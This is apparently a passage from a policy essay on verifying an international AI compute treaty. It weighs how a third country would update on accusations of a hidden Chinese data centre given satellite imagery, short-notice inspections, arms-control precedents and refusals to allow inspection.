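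The plan calls its verification "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes the broader objection that both governments would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules of evidence. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticises the plan for explaining in detail how to make computing visible but including no procedure for making decisions.

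Friedman also reports that the plan's developers see a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that estimate is right, the agreement could easily fail before a secret project made a difference. Suspicion of a secret project might contribute to the failure, even if no such project existed.

### Convincing a treaty partner

Suppose an agent's report and other secret evidence have made American intelligence 95% confident that China has a hidden data centre. A third country in the treaty cannot question the agent, and it remembers that Colin Powell's claims about Iraqi weapons were wrong. The American accusation might raise its confidence that the data centre exists only from 10% to 18%.

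The United States could also show satellite images, which the Federation of American Scientists considers a layer of independent verification. But an image of a large building with chillers would not prove that somebody is training a forbidden model inside.

An inspection could bring the two governments' views much closer together. Suppose inspectors would find the chips 80% of the time if the chips were there, and would wrongly report a violation 1% of the time if they were not. If the inspectors found chips, the third country's estimate would rise from 18% to about 95%. If they found nothing, it would fall to about 4%. The third country would not need to know anything about the agent, as long as it trusted the inspectors.

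Such visits have precedents. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to resist. Arms control treaties also forbid states to interfere with satellites and other national technical means, but a state could hide a data centre indoors without interfering with any satellite.

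Inspectors would need to arrive quickly. The Soviet hosts of the 1991 visits had cleaned their laboratories before the British and American team arrived, and a few lorries could remove thousands of chips from a data centre. The substation and cooling pipes would be harder to remove, but they could have served some other kind of computing. Requesting an inspection could also endanger the source, because the accused government would ask how anybody knew which building to choose. The requesting government might protect its agent by asking to inspect several sites, including some it did not suspect.

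An honest government might also refuse an inspection for legitimate reasons. Friedman points out that a government could use inspections to collect intelligence, and a data centre may contain valuable models or military work. If a cheat would refuse 90% of the time and an honest government 30% of the time, a refusal would raise the third country's estimate from 18% to about 40%. That would justify more pressure but leave plenty of doubt. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal as a violation. Other members could then act on the refusal, which they had all seen, without first agreeing about the secret evidence.
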